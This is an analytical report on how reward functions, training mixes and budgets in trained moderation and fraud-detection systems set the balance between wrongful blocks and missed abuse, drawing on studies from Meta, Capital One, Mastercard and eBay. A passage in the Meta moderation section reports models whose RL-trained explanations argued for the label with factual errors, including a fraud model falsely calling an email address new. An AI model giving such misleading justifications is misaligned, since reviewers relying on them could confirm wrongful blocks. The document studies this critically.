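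*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) preserves an inequality by putting several labels into one prompt. It describes a model from the bank Capital One that checks a user's message to an AI system against a list of rules, about six at a time in this stage of training, and gives a verdict on each. The model can reason before a verdict or skip the reasoning to save time. The basic reward is +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one after reasoning and −0.5 for a wrong one without it. When the model chooses to reason and gets the verdict wrong, the penalty is usually adjusted to −1.25 if it would have been right without reasoning, or −0.75 if it would have been wrong anyway.

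These penalties are the same for a wrongful flag and a missed violation, but the averaging treats the two errors differently. By default, training averages the scores separately over the rules that the message breaks and the rules it respects, then weights the two averages equally. Suppose a message breaks one of six rules. The verdict on that rule makes up half of the score, and each of the other five verdicts makes up a tenth, so a miss lowers the score five times as much as a wrongful flag. Group normalisation cannot remove this ratio, because both kinds of error can occur in the same group.

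Kazemi Rad and colleagues introduced the averaging to stop the model from earning easy rewards by labeling every message compliant. They did not present it as a judgment about how to weigh wrongful flags against missed violations. Their main results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number and therefore don't show how many wrongful flags the averaging produced.

### The training mix as a hidden price

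Even a reward that treats both errors equally can produce a very unequal system if nobody corrects for a difference between the training mix and live traffic. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate the ratio. The researchers trained three sizes of the Qwen3 language model on orders from a Chinese payment company, using GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes the advantages in the same way. The reward had one part for a correct verdict and a smaller part for the right format.

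Lin and colleagues used a training set of 2,314 fraudulent and 2,586 honest orders, or 47% fraud. They kept the test set close to the real proportions, with 480 fraudulent and 4,520 honest orders, or 9.6% fraud. They balanced the training set because a model rewarded for accuracy on mostly honest orders could earn high rewards by approving everything.

The implied price follows from the two proportions:

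- Training had 2,314/2,586 = 0.895 frauds per honest order.
- The test set had 480/4,520 = 0.106 frauds per honest order.
- Frauds were therefore 0.895/0.106 = 8.4 times as common, relative to honest orders, in training as in the test.

An ideal learner rewarded for accuracy flags a kind of order if more than half of such orders in training are fraudulent. A kind of order exactly at that threshold has one honest order for each fraud in training, but 8.4 for each fraud in the test set. In the test set, the learner therefore flags any kind of order with a fraud rate above 1/(1 + 8.4), or about 11%. It wrongly flags up to 8.4 buyers for each fraud it stops.

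Lin and colleagues never chose how to weigh missed frauds against wrongful blocks. The weighting follows from their decision to maximize F1, which treats the two errors unequally. They chose F1 because they consider the costs symmetric, since wrongful blocks cost merchants revenue and missed frauds cost banks money. F1 equals twice the number of frauds caught, divided by the sum of orders flagged and actual frauds. Flagging one more order with fraud probability q adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 whenever q is more than half the current F1. Their best F1 was 0.36, so at that level flagging any order with a fraud probability above 18% raises the score. This is equivalent to treating a missed fraud as about 4.6 times as bad as a wrongful block.

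Training greatly reduced the number of wrongly flagged buyers:

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 37.1% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 10.6% | 10.4% | 30.8% |
| 8B | 84.4% | 42.5% | 79.4% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 31.2% |
| 14B | 52.9% | 46.0% | 50.4% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 27.8% |

Before training, all three models had precision close to the 9.6% expected from flagging orders at random, and they differed mainly in how often they flagged orders. After training, their error rates were similar, as one would expect if the reward and the training mix had given them a common threshold. A further version of each model had to answer briefly, using a list of known warning signs. These versions missed more fraud and wrongly flagged more honest orders, with recall of 33–35% and false positive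 rates of 23–27%. Models trained with the same reward and mix can therefore still have different error rates if one is less able to tell fraud from honest orders.

Whether the 8B model is worth using depends on how much worse a missed fraud is than a wrongful block. After training, it missed 276 frauds and wrongly flagged about 451 honest orders, a total of about 727 errors. Approving every order would have produced only 480 errors, all of them missed frauds. If the two kinds of error were equally bad, the company would do better without the model. If a missed fraud is 8.4 times as bad as a wrongful block, the model is clearly worth using, because its errors are equivalent to about 2,800 wrongful blocks, against about 4,000 for approving every order.

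The ratio also changes with the share of orders that are fraudulent. If 1% of the orders the same model screened were fraudulent, the threshold implied by its training would fall to about 1.1% and the ratio would rise to about 89:1. A company can shift the ratio this way without changing the reward, for example by using the model in a new market.

Selecting training examples for difficulty can have a similar effect. In Liu and colleagues' study of moderation at Meta, a model trained on only the 61 examples where its sampled answers had disagreed did about as well as one trained on all 677. If violations are more common among the difficult examples than in the full set, training on only the difficult ones lowers the threshold for enforcement.

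### What happened at Meta

A company that finds its training mix sets an unwanted balance between wrongful and missed enforcement could try to correct it after training by moving the threshold. Liu and colleagues planned to set the threshold this way, and their study shows why this is difficult with a model that reasons in writing.

They trained Qwen models on three yes-or-no moderation tasks from Meta's production data, called Task 1, Task 2 and Task 3. Their example prompt gives the model a piece of content and the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. The model works through the rules in order and then gives its verdict.

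At first the reward depended only on whether the verdict matched the label, so training did not preserve the model's reasoning. The explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and in the end the model wrote little more than "True" or "False".

Liu and colleagues then used a reward with four equally weighted parts:

- accuracy, for a verdict that matches the label;
- format, for putting the reasoning and the verdict in the required form;
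- length, for an explanation within a target range;
- a rubric score, for reasoning that follows the rules, which another language model or human annotations supply.

None of the four rewards penalizes a wrongful removal differently from a missed violation, but adding the length reward still changed the balance of errors on Task 1. Recall for Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 49% to 67%, while precision barely changed, from 46% to 45%. For every 100 violations, that means 18 fewer misses and about 24 more wrongful removals. The size of the effect is doubtful because the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, and a second model, Qwen3 8B, showed a much smaller change. Adding the rubric score improved precision to 54% for both models and raised their recall to about 70%. At the reported operating point, nearly half of the removals on this task would still have been wrong.

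The number of samples used for each training update made a larger difference than either reward. When Liu and colleagues increased it from 128 to 1,024, recall at 90% precision on Task 1 rose from 0.18 to 0.81. A platform that compares two rewards without keeping such settings fixed could easily credit the reward with an improvement caused by the settings.

Longer explanations were not necessarily more honest. Models trained on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning kept a tidy format but made more factual errors about the rules. Liu and colleagues describe their explanations as plausible arguments "crafted to support the ground-truth label". Factual errors appeared to decline when the explanations became shorter, but only because they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

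Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in fraud detection. After training, the share of the 14B model's explanations that passed a strict factual check fell by 46.7 percentage points, even though its F1 score doubled. In one case, the model treated an email address as suspicious on the false ground that it had never been used before, when it had first been seen 1,960 days earlier. A reviewer who relied on such an explanation could confirm a wrongful block. The two smaller models' pass rates stayed above 80%, so the reward does not always cause this problem.

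### Why the threshold is hard to move afterwards

Liu and colleagues score a post by the probability that the model assigns to the word for "violation" when it writes its verdict. By then the model has usually stated its conclusion in its reasoning, so the probability is almost always close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changes few decisions if hardly any scores lie between those values.

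The uncertainty lies in the reasoning instead. The model might conclude that a post breaks the rules in one attempt and that it doesn't in the next. Liu and colleagues therefore sample several attempts and average their scores:

P(violation | post) = average over reasonings r of P(violation | r, post).

If six of eight attempts give a score of 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average is about 0.75, which leaves room to choose a threshold. But on Task 2, averaging raised recall at 90% precision by only 0.05 at most. Four attempts were enough for that gain, and 32 did no better.

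Reinforcement learning limits what averaging can recover. As in the toy model, a fully trained model gives the same verdict on all posts it cannot tell apart. If 60% of those posts break a rule, the average verdict would be close to 1, not 0.6. Liu and colleagues measured part of this change on Task 2. Before reinforcement learning, a single attempt was right on 72% of posts and a majority vote of 32 attempts was right on 77%. Afterwards, the figures were 82% and 83%. Further attempts added little because the model had become more accurate and more consistent.

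A reflection step worked much better on Task 3. The model gives a first verdict, answers specific questions, such as whether the post contains a web address, and then gives a final verdict. A platform that required 90% of its removals to be correct could have caught 59% of violations with this step, up from 5% without it (recall at 90% precision). A broader measure of how well the scores rank posts improved less, from 0.77 to 0.89, which suggests that the original scores were particularly poor for the posts the model was surest about. The result comes from one task, so it does not show how much reflection would help elsewhere.

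### Rewarding honest probabilities

A designer can ask the model to state a probability and reward it for being accurate, instead of extracting a probability from a model trained to give verdicts. If the stated probabilities are calibrated, the company can choose its threshold later, whereas the abstention rewards described earlier build a particular threshold into training.

A standard reward for this purpose is the Brier score, the squared error of the stated probability, with a minus sign. If the model states a probability c and the true probability is q, its average reward is

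−q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c².

The slope of this expression with respect to c is 2(q − c), so the reward is highest when c equals q. For example, if 60% of similar posts break a rule, the model gets the highest reward by stating 60%.

Group normalisation undermines this reward too. Suppose 70% of some kind of post are violations, and for each post the model writes one answer that states 60% and one that states 80%. The rewards are:

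| | Stated 60% | Stated 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Post breaks a rule | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Post breaks no rule | −0.36 | −0.64 |

The answer of 80% scores 0.12 better than the answer of 60% on violations and 0.28 worse on innocent posts. Over many posts the two differences cancel (0.7 × 0.12 = 0.3 × 0.28), as they should, since both answers are equally far from 70%. But with two answers in a group, dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The answer of 80% then receives +1 on 70% of posts and −1 on the other 30%, an average of +0.4, so training pushes the stated probability up. The same thing happens when the two answers are 80% and 90%. A reward meant to produce honest probabilities therefore drives them towards 0 or 1. Leaving out the division avoids this.

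Rewards based on the probability of the verdict word can also stop separating good reasoning from bad. Kazemi Rad and colleagues, who considered two such rewards for *AdaGuard* and adopted neither, note that the reward becomes almost constant once the model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1. They instead generated a second verdict without reasoning and checked whether the reasoning had changed the result. This helps the model decide when to reason, but it does not give the company a probability on which to set a threshold.

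Even perfectly calibrated probabilities depend on the mix of cases in training. A model calibrated on Lin and colleagues' training set would assign a 50% probability of fraud to an order that has an 11% chance of being fraudulent in their test set. If the model outputs probabilities, the company can make the correction described earlier and then apply its chosen cost ratio. If the model outputs only "True" or "False", the company can do neither, and would have to retrain the model to change the ratio.

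## How does a deployed system weigh several harms at once?

A company can change the balance of errors without retraining its models if the models only predict harms and a separate step weighs them. Meta's Predictive Response Optimization (PRO) works this way. In 2023 Wilson and colleagues tested it on Instagram and Facebook against scraping, the automated collection of users' data. PRO also chooses among several responses to a suspicious account, so it weighs more outcomes than a wrongful ban and a missed scraper.

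### From budgets to a reward

Wilson and colleagues begin with a limit on each kind of cost. They look for the set of actions, one for each account, that will

minimise total abuse, subject to total cost ≤ budget for every kind of cost.

The running example is spam. Abuse is the number of spam posts over a coming period, and cost is the number of honest posts that enforcement prevents, including those the owner of a disabled account would have written. Both are measured against doing nothing, so doing nothing has zero cost and at least one solution always fits the budgets.

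Solving this problem exactly would mean deciding about all accounts together, because they share the budgets. Each network has more than a billion users, so PRO decides about one account at a time. It picks the action with the lowest predicted value of

spam posts + w × honest posts blocked.

The reward is the negative of this sum. Blocking one honest post counts the same as allowing w spam posts, so w is the inverse of the cost ratio k used earlier. If there are several kinds of abuse and cost, each has its own weight, which also converts it into a common unit.

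### What a milder action changes

Suppose an account belongs either to a spammer, who would publish ten spam posts, or to an honest user, who would publish ten honest ones. Let q be the probability that it belongs to a spammer, and let w be 4. A CAPTCHA stops seven posts if the user is a spammer and half a post on average if the user is honest.

| Action | Spam posts if a spammer | Honest posts lost if honest | Weighted harm |
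|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10q |
| Show a CAPTCHA | 3 | 0.5 | 3q + 2(1 − q) |
| Disable the account | 0 | 10 | 40(1 − q) |

Without the CAPTCHA, the best choice is to disable every account that is more than 80% likely to belong to a spammer. With it, the threshold for disabling rises to 93%, and accounts between 22% and 93% get a CAPTCHA. Fewer honest users lose their accounts, and some spammers the system would have left alone now get a CAPTCHA. But more honest users face some enforcement. In a group where 30% are spammers, everyone gets a CAPTCHA, including the 70% who did nothing wrong.

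The more a CAPTCHA bothers honest users, the less this helps. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) measured typical solving times from about 4 seconds for ticking a box to 18–42 seconds for some puzzle games. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 paid participants (30%) gave up before the end. They faced ten CAPTCHAs and had less at stake than their own accounts, so the figure for a single CAPTCHA on a social network could be quite different. If a CAPTCHA did make honest users abandon 30% of their posts, the range in which it was the best choice would shrink to 63–90%.

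A CAPTCHA must also stop abuse. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that current AI agents pass many existing types, so a CAPTCHA probably stops less abuse now than in Meta's 2023 tests. If it stopped only one spam post in ten, it would be the best choice only between 67% and 81%, and the threshold for disabling accounts would fall back almost to its level without a CAPTCHA.

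The average of half a post could mean that every honest user loses an occasional post, or that one in twenty loses access completely. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the organisation that sets web standards, explains that many people with disabilities cannot complete CAPTCHAs. A blind person's screen reader, for example, cannot process a distorted image of text, so the mild action blocks that person completely.

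### Predicting harms and trying actions

PRO has a separate model for each combination of a harm and an action. The spam example has two harms and three actions, so it needs six models. Each is a linear regression that uses facts about the account, such as its age, how often it sends requests and which actions PRO has already taken against it. Meta trained the Instagram models on 8 million accounts, with 201 facts about each, and the Facebook models on 8 million accounts, with 15 facts about each. It retrained the models daily, mostly on recent data. The first training data came from the hand-written rules that PRO was meant to replace.

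Each model predicts an average and a degree of uncertainty. PRO draws a random value from each action's predicted range and takes the action with the best draw, a method based on Thompson sampling. Suppose one action has a predicted harm of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a less familiar one has a predicted harm of 6 with a standard deviation of 3. PRO will choose the less familiar action about 38% of the time. If that action works badly, its uncertainty shrinks and PRO chooses it less often.

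This exploration let Meta add a new action on Facebook without writing rules for when to use it. The action logged an account out everywhere and then allowed only one device at a time. For about the first month, while PRO was still learning when to use the action, its choices fluctuated and some users received poorly chosen actions. Automated requests were higher during that month, and users were less active. In the last five days of the test (25–29 August 2023), with over a million accounts in each group, automated requests were 3.0% lower than without the new action (p = 0.008). Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly.

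Exploration and daily retraining also helped PRO respond to a mistake by Meta's engineers. An Instagram identity check asked people to upload photos of their faces, and a bug prevented some of them from completing it. PRO's models detected the resulting harm, and within two days PRO had stopped choosing the check, without manual intervention. This protected other users, but anyone already stuck still needed the engineers to fix the bug.

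Scrapers also adapt. In spring 2023 Meta added a warning that suspected scrapers on Instagram had to acknowledge before continuing. In a test from 24 March to 6 April, with about 804,000 accounts in each group, adding the warning reduced scraping by 15% with no significant change in time spent. PRO chose the warning 13% of the time during the test but only 4% a month later, because some scrapers had learned to get past it. Honest users who resemble those scrapers may then face a harsher action, even though their own behaviour has not changed.

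### Resetting the weights

A controller adjusts the weights to keep PRO within its budgets. It takes a sample of the previous day's accounts, tries sets of weights close to the current ones and uses the models to predict what PRO would do with each set. It then adopts the set with the least predicted abuse among those that meet every budget. If PRO exceeds a cost budget, the weight on that cost rises. If part of the budget is unused, the weight can fall. Changing the weights doesn't require retraining the models, but the method assumes that one day's accounts resemble the next day's.

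In this design, people choose the budgets and the controller works out the weights, so the weight on wrongful blocks can change without anyone deciding to change it. Wilson and colleagues publish neither the budgets nor the weights. Their formula for the controller also multiplies each measured harm by its weight before comparing it with the budget. As printed, the formula would let the controller meet a budget by lowering the weight without reducing the harm. The original budget problem doesn't include this multiplication, so it may be a notation error.

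### The experiments on Instagram and Facebook

The main experiments included only accounts that Meta's existing classifiers had flagged as automated at thresholds that gave each classifier 90% precision. Meta randomly assigned each account to PRO or to the existing rules. The Instagram experiment ran from 25 September to 8 October 2023, with 545,949 accounts under PRO and 546,289 under the rules. The Facebook experiment ran from 7 August to 3 October 2023, with 494,724 accounts under PRO and 495,083 under the rules. The Facebook results cover only the last 14 days.

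The system measured abuse as the number of scraping requests, weighted by how much personal information each one returned. It measured the harm from blocking by lost days of activity and by days on which a user filed a bug report, since people often mistake a wrongful block for a malfunction.

| Average per account over 14 days | Existing rules | PRO | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: weighted scraping requests | 16,700 | 6,830 | −59.2% | <0.01 |
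| Instagram: days active | 2.94 | 2.98 | +1.4% | <0.001 |
| Instagram: bug-report days (per 1,000 accounts) | 2.50 | 2.80 | +12.0% | 0.089 |
| Facebook: weighted scraping requests | 3,540 | 3,380 | −4.5% | 0.0395 |
| Facebook: days active | 3.26 | 3.25 | −0.43% | 0.0777 |
| Facebook: bug-report days (per 1,000 accounts) | 1.20 | 0.96 | −20.2% | 0.163 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if PRO and the rules really had the same effect.

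The 59% reduction on Instagram came from comparing PRO with very simple rules, which disabled an account if a classifier's score passed a cut-off and otherwise did nothing. PRO could choose among nine responses, including a CAPTCHA, a code sent by text message and ending only the suspicious session, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of having more actions. Facebook's more sophisticated rules also used an account's age and history, and could send it through the recovery process for hacked accounts. Wilson and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction on Facebook to these better rules and to having spent less effort adapting PRO to Facebook. The uncertainty in that reduction is also large, since the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 9%.

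Both figures describe scraping by flagged accounts. The experiments did not include scrapers that the classifiers missed, so PRO may not have reduced all scraping on Instagram by 59%.

### Over-enforcement on Mobile Web

A few months before these experiments, Meta noticed signs that PRO was acting too harshly against people who used Instagram in a phone's web browser ("Mobile Web"). The team added lost days of activity on Mobile Web to the harms PRO weighs, trained models to predict that loss, and used the controller to calculate new weights. After the change, days active on Mobile Web rose by 68% (p = 0.02) and scraping fell by 12% (p = 0.006).

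If the change caused the whole increase, activity among these users had previously been about 40% lower than it needed to be. Such a loss is easy to miss in Instagram's total activity. If Mobile Web made up 2% of that total, for example, a 40% loss there would reduce the total by only 0.8%. Once Mobile Web had its own cost, PRO weighed that loss separately.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because there was no control group. Meta considered the problem serious enough to correct immediately, so the team compared the week of 20–26 June 2023 with the week of 29 June–5 July. Anything else that changed between the two weeks, including the 4 July holiday in the United States, could have affected the result. Wilson and colleagues also report a 68% decrease in "user churn" (people leaving) in their introduction but a 68% increase in days active, a different quantity, in their detailed results.

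Meta used the same procedure to reduce its own spending on text messages. It added their price to the reward as a cost and tested the change from 17 to 23 September 2023, with about 1.28 million accounts in each group. Spending fell by 80%, and scraping did not change significantly. PRO replaced many of the text-message checks with other actions, but Wilson and colleagues give no figures for how this affected users. The reward treats message spending and lost days of activity in the same way, so only the weights determine how a dollar compares with a day.

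### Did PRO have "no negative impact"?

Wilson and colleagues conclude that PRO reduced abuse "with no negative impact to users". In the table, however, bug reports rose on Instagram and activity fell on Facebook. Neither change was statistically significant, but that doesn't show there was no harm. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the stricter test that Spotify uses for measures that must not get worse. The company states in advance how much deterioration it would tolerate, and the experiment has to rule out anything larger.

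The published p-values allow a rough version of this test. For bug reports on Instagram, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 26%. At the usual 5% level, PRO would fail the test unless Meta would tolerate a rise of about 24%. For activity on Facebook, PRO would pass with a tolerance of 1% but fail at 0.5%. Other results favour PRO, since activity rose on Instagram and bug reports may have fallen on Facebook.

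"No negative impact" also means no worse than the existing rules, which on Instagram meant disabling accounts. An honest person who had to enter a code may have been better off than under those rules but worse off than if Meta had left the account alone.

The measures provide little information about honest users. At 90% precision, roughly one flagged account in ten belongs to someone who did nothing wrong, and days active is averaged over all flagged accounts. On Instagram, this average rose by 0.04 days, but it would have risen by the same amount if honest users had each lost 0.2 days and scrapers had each gained 0.07. Lost activity also doesn't measure harm to a person, because a two-day lockout counts the same for a shop owner as for a casual user.

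Bug reports could in principle reveal some of this harm, but PRO could not predict them. Wilson and colleagues scale their models' errors so that a model predicting zero for every account would score 1. The bug-report models scored 1.13 on Instagram and 0.99 on Facebook, essentially no better than assuming that nobody would ever complain. They attribute this to how rare bug reports are. The models for days active did much better, with errors of 0.24 and 0.33, so in practice lost activity was the main harm from enforcement that PRO could take into account when choosing an action.

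Honest "power users", who use the site so intensively that they look automated, are particularly exposed to wrongful enforcement. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that these users are so few that over-enforcement against them "doesn't meaningfully impact the global cost metrics". If they made up one account in a thousand and PRO locked out every one of them, average activity might fall by only about 0.1%. Optimizing only totals therefore gives them almost no protection. Wilson and colleagues suggest adding new costs or actions for such groups, as they did for Mobile Web, but someone first has to notice the problem.

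Their broader reply is that any system against abuse will harm some people, either through the abuse it misses or through excessive enforcement. PRO is meant to reduce both harms across the whole platform, and not every decision can be perfect. They argue that the experiments significantly reduced overall harm, and that limiting the experiments to accounts flagged with high confidence kept the risk to honest users reasonable. This is a fair defence of replacing Instagram's old rules, since scraping fell by a large amount and the average user was no less active, but it doesn't answer the concern about power users.

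Wilson and colleagues write that "false positive" does not strictly apply to PRO, which chooses actions instead of classifying accounts. The nearest equivalent is "over-enforcement", an action that later information shows to have done too much harm. But PRO measures harm to users by lost activity and bug reports, so it may record none when someone who broke no rule solves a CAPTCHA without complaint and carries on as before.

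### Budgets or weights?

A budget and a weight that lead to the same decisions today can lead to very different ones next month. Suppose a platform can only disable accounts or leave them alone, and has three groups of 1,000 suspicious accounts each. Scrapers make up 95% of group A, 80% of group B and 60% of group C. The platform could use a weight that treats disabling an honest account as being as bad as missing three scrapers, or it could set a budget of 250 honest accounts disabled per week. In an ordinary week, either would lead it to disable groups A and B.

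| | Weight of 3: honest accounts disabled | Weight of 3: scrapers stopped | Budget of 250: honest accounts disabled | Budget of 250: scrapers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 250 | 1,750 | 250 | 1,750 |
| 5,000 more scrapers join group C | 650 | 7,350 | 250 | 3,750 |
| 90% of all scrapers leave | 0 | 0 | 250 | 175 |

During the attack, the weight allows the platform to disable 650 honest accounts because each additional block stops so many scrapers. The budget limits that number to 250 but lets more scrapers through. When most scrapers leave, the budget produces the worse result. The platform still disables 250 honest accounts, but stops only 175 scrapers, because a system that minimises abuse will use its whole budget as long as further blocks stop any abuse. A minimum weight alongside the budget would prevent this.

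The attack also shows why adjusting a weight cannot always reproduce a budget. If at most 250 honest accounts may be disabled, the best choice is to disable group A and half of group C. But any weight between 4 and 14 disables both groups entirely, including 450 honest accounts, and a weight above 14 disables only group A, including 50 honest accounts. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing can happen in machine learning more generally. They also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried came within a percentage point of the target, but a method that adjusted the weight during training came that close with 15 of 20 settings.

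Their main argument for stated limits is accountability. People can check and contest a stated limit, and raising it is a visible decision. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. PRO mostly lacks this advantage so far, because Meta has not published its budget and outsiders cannot check it.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weight is often better when a company wants to discourage something but has no clear acceptable level for it. Wrongful enforcement can be like this, since there is no obvious reason to accept 250 wrongly disabled accounts but not 251. A weight also makes explicit how much one harm matters compared with another, which a budget leaves open. Ramirez and colleagues add that a model can stay within a limit when tested on its training data and still exceed it in use.

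A budget also has to count the right losses. Reuters reported in November 2025 on a different kind of budget at Meta, in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to an internal document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. The figure included revenue from scam advertisements as well as from honest ones that Meta blocked by mistake. Correctly blocking a scam therefore used up as much of the budget as wrongly blocking an honest business that brought in the same revenue. Meta replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

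According to the same documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and it charged suspected advertisers higher ad prices when its systems were less certain. If a ban were the only option, a 95% threshold would mean weighing one wrongful ban the same as 19 missed scammers. A higher price harms an honest advertiser less than a ban does, but people can still lose money to the scams that continue to run. Meta said that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue declined slightly after it introduced the charge.

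PRO's activity cost has a defect similar to the revenue limit's, because it counts both scrapers who leave after a ban and wrongly banned users as lost activity. To budget for wrongful enforcement alone, Meta would need to identify which affected accounts were honest, for example by having people review a random sample.

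## What do the rewards of fraud-blocking systems say a wrongly blocked buyer is worth?

Meta keeps PRO's weights secret, but several teams that built payment-blocking systems have published their full reward functions. Applying the threshold formula to such a function shows how many dollars of honest purchases the system would block to stop one more dollar of fraud.

### Whose loss counts

The value placed on a wrongly blocked buyer depends heavily on whose losses the designer includes. Suppose a card issuer wrongly declines a €100 purchase. The shop may lose the whole sale. The issuer loses much less, because it earns only an interchange fee, a small percentage of each payment. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) uses a fee of 1.75% and assumes that half of wrongly declined purchases will not go through on that card. The issuer's expected loss is then about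 88 cents. If a missed fraud costs the issuer the full €100, it would do best to decline any payment with more than a 0.9% chance of being fraudulent, even if that means blocking up to 114 honest buyers for each thief.

The same paper cites an estimate by the research firm Javelin that wrongly blocked sales totaled $118 billion, compared with $9 billion of card fraud. At the value the issuer places on a blocked sale, those sales would count as a loss of only about $1 billion.

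Other designers count only the work a block creates and leave out what the buyer loses. For example, *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes a model that sets the cost of a wrongful block at the cost of contacting the cardholder.

### Two early systems: staff time and card fees

Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, trained a system to decide how suspicious a card payment must look before a bank alerts the customer. The system used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each available action. Every hour it chose one of 11 cut-offs on a fraud score, and its reward was

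(value of fraud caught − value of fraud missed) × hour of the day.

The last factor discourages the system from using up its alerts early in the day. Shen and Kurshan left wrongful alerts out of the reward because such alerts produce no direct fraud savings or losses. With no penalty for wrongful alerts, the threshold is zero, and the best choice would be to alert every customer.

Only staff capacity limits the number of wrongful alerts. The simulated bank could process 500 alerts a day and dropped the rest, so a wrongful alert mattered only if it displaced one that would have caught fraud. If the bank hired more staff, the reward would encourage more wrongful alerts. The test data contained about 31 frauds a day, so on an average day a system that used all 500 alerts would send at least 469 of them to honest customers. Over three months, the system saved a net $334,158, 5% more than the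 best fixed cut-off ($317,247).

A reward from Mastercard does put a price on wrongful declines. Vimal, Kayathwal and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Payment Fraud*, based it on the issuer's fee of about 2%:

| | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | +log(amount) | −0.02 × log(amount) |
| Approve | −log(amount) | +0.02 × log(amount) |

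The threshold is 0.04/2.04, or about 2%, so the model would decline up to 50 honest buyers for each fraud. The logarithm makes a $1,000 payment count only three times as much as a $10 one. Below $1 the logarithm is negative, so the printed formula would reward the model for approving fraud. Such small payments can matter because, according to the 2020 survey, thieves may test a stolen card with small purchases before making large ones.

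Vimal and colleagues added a second reward for keeping down both the share of honest payments declined and the share of fraud approved over the last 4,000 payments. A setting called β determines which of the two rates matters more. On a public set of online payments, raising β from 0.5 to 3 increased recall from 35% to 41% and reduced precision from 48% to 35%.

They also compared their reward with two simpler ones, which give +1 or −1 for each decision on a fraudulent payment and a smaller amount, λ, for each decision on an honest one. The table shows the results on about 118,000 test payments.

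| Reward | Implied threshold | Honest dollars declined | Fraudulent dollars declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees plus balance of rates | 2% (fees alone) | $146,196 | $128,177 |
| λ = ratio of frauds to honest payments | 3.5% | $651,355 | $217,989 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9.1% | $1,479,935 | $286,429 |

A higher threshold should mean fewer wrongful declines, but here higher thresholds come with more of them. The balance term might explain the low figure in the top row, but not the figures in the other two rows, which differ only in λ. The models probably did not reach the thresholds their rewards imply during training. A published reward is therefore better evidence of what the designers asked for than of what customers experienced.

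### How a language model wrote eBay's reward

eBay checks each payment twice, once before the card issuer sees it and once after the issuer has approved it. The company prefers to stop fraud at the early checkpoint, partly to avoid penalties from issuers. In the 2025 system that Qu and colleagues describe, a small neural network receives risk scores from eBay's older models and gives a probability of blocking at each checkpoint. People had first written its reward from a minimum precision, as described earlier. The researchers then asked a language model to write a better one.

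The process works as follows:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the training code. In one version it also receives examples of rewards that people have written.
2. It writes about ten new reward functions as computer code.
3. A program checks the code and trains a separate blocking model with each valid reward.
4. The program measures each blocking model's precision at 80%, 85% and 90% recall, counting dollars instead of payments.
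5. The language model receives the results and the best reward so far, and tries again. The cycle runs about 60 times.

Researchers developed this kind of search mainly for robots and games. According to *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025), an early version outperformed human-designed rewards on most of the complex tasks tried, but required a great deal of computing. The instructions have also passed from one field to another. In its prompt, eBay tells the language model that it is a "reward engineer" whose job is to solve the task as effectively as possible, and *MLREF* (2026), a more recent system, uses almost the same sentence.

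eBay's prompt asks for more fraud blocked and more honest sales approved, and for less fraud missed and fewer honest sales blocked. It does not specify how much any of these is worth compared with the others, so the language model had to choose the prices itself.

The training data contained 2.14 million payments from two weeks of September 2023, and 28,226 of them (1.3%) were fraudulent. The main test used 522,105 payments from the next 16 days, including 825 frauds (0.16%).

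### What a wrongful block cost in the 2025 rewards

Qu and colleagues print two rewards by the same language model, Mixtral-8x7B. At the early checkpoint, their values are:

| | Written without examples | Written with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct block | +1.2 | +1.15 |
| Wrongful block | −0.1 | −0.0069 |
| Missed fraud | −0.5 | −0.1725 |
| Honest payment approved | 0 | 0 |
| Implied threshold | 5.6% | 0.5% |
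| Wrongful blocks accepted to avoid one miss of equal size | 17 | 192 |

With the reward written without examples, the threshold for blocking is a 0.1/(0.1 + 1.2 + 0.5), or 5.6%, chance of fraud. With the reward written with examples, it is 0.0069/(0.0069 + 1.15 + 0.1725), or 0.5%, and the penalty for wrongly blocking a dollar is only 0.006 times the reward for catching a dollar of fraud. This second threshold is below the 1.3% share of fraud in the training data, so if frauds were of average size, a model that could not tell fraud from honest payments would get the most reward by blocking everyone.

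These calculations cover only the early checkpoint. The system can still earn a reward by catching a missed fraud at the late checkpoint, so an early miss loses less reward. But even if the late checkpoint caught every remaining fraud and wrongly blocked nobody, the early thresholds would rise only to about 11% and 1.6%.

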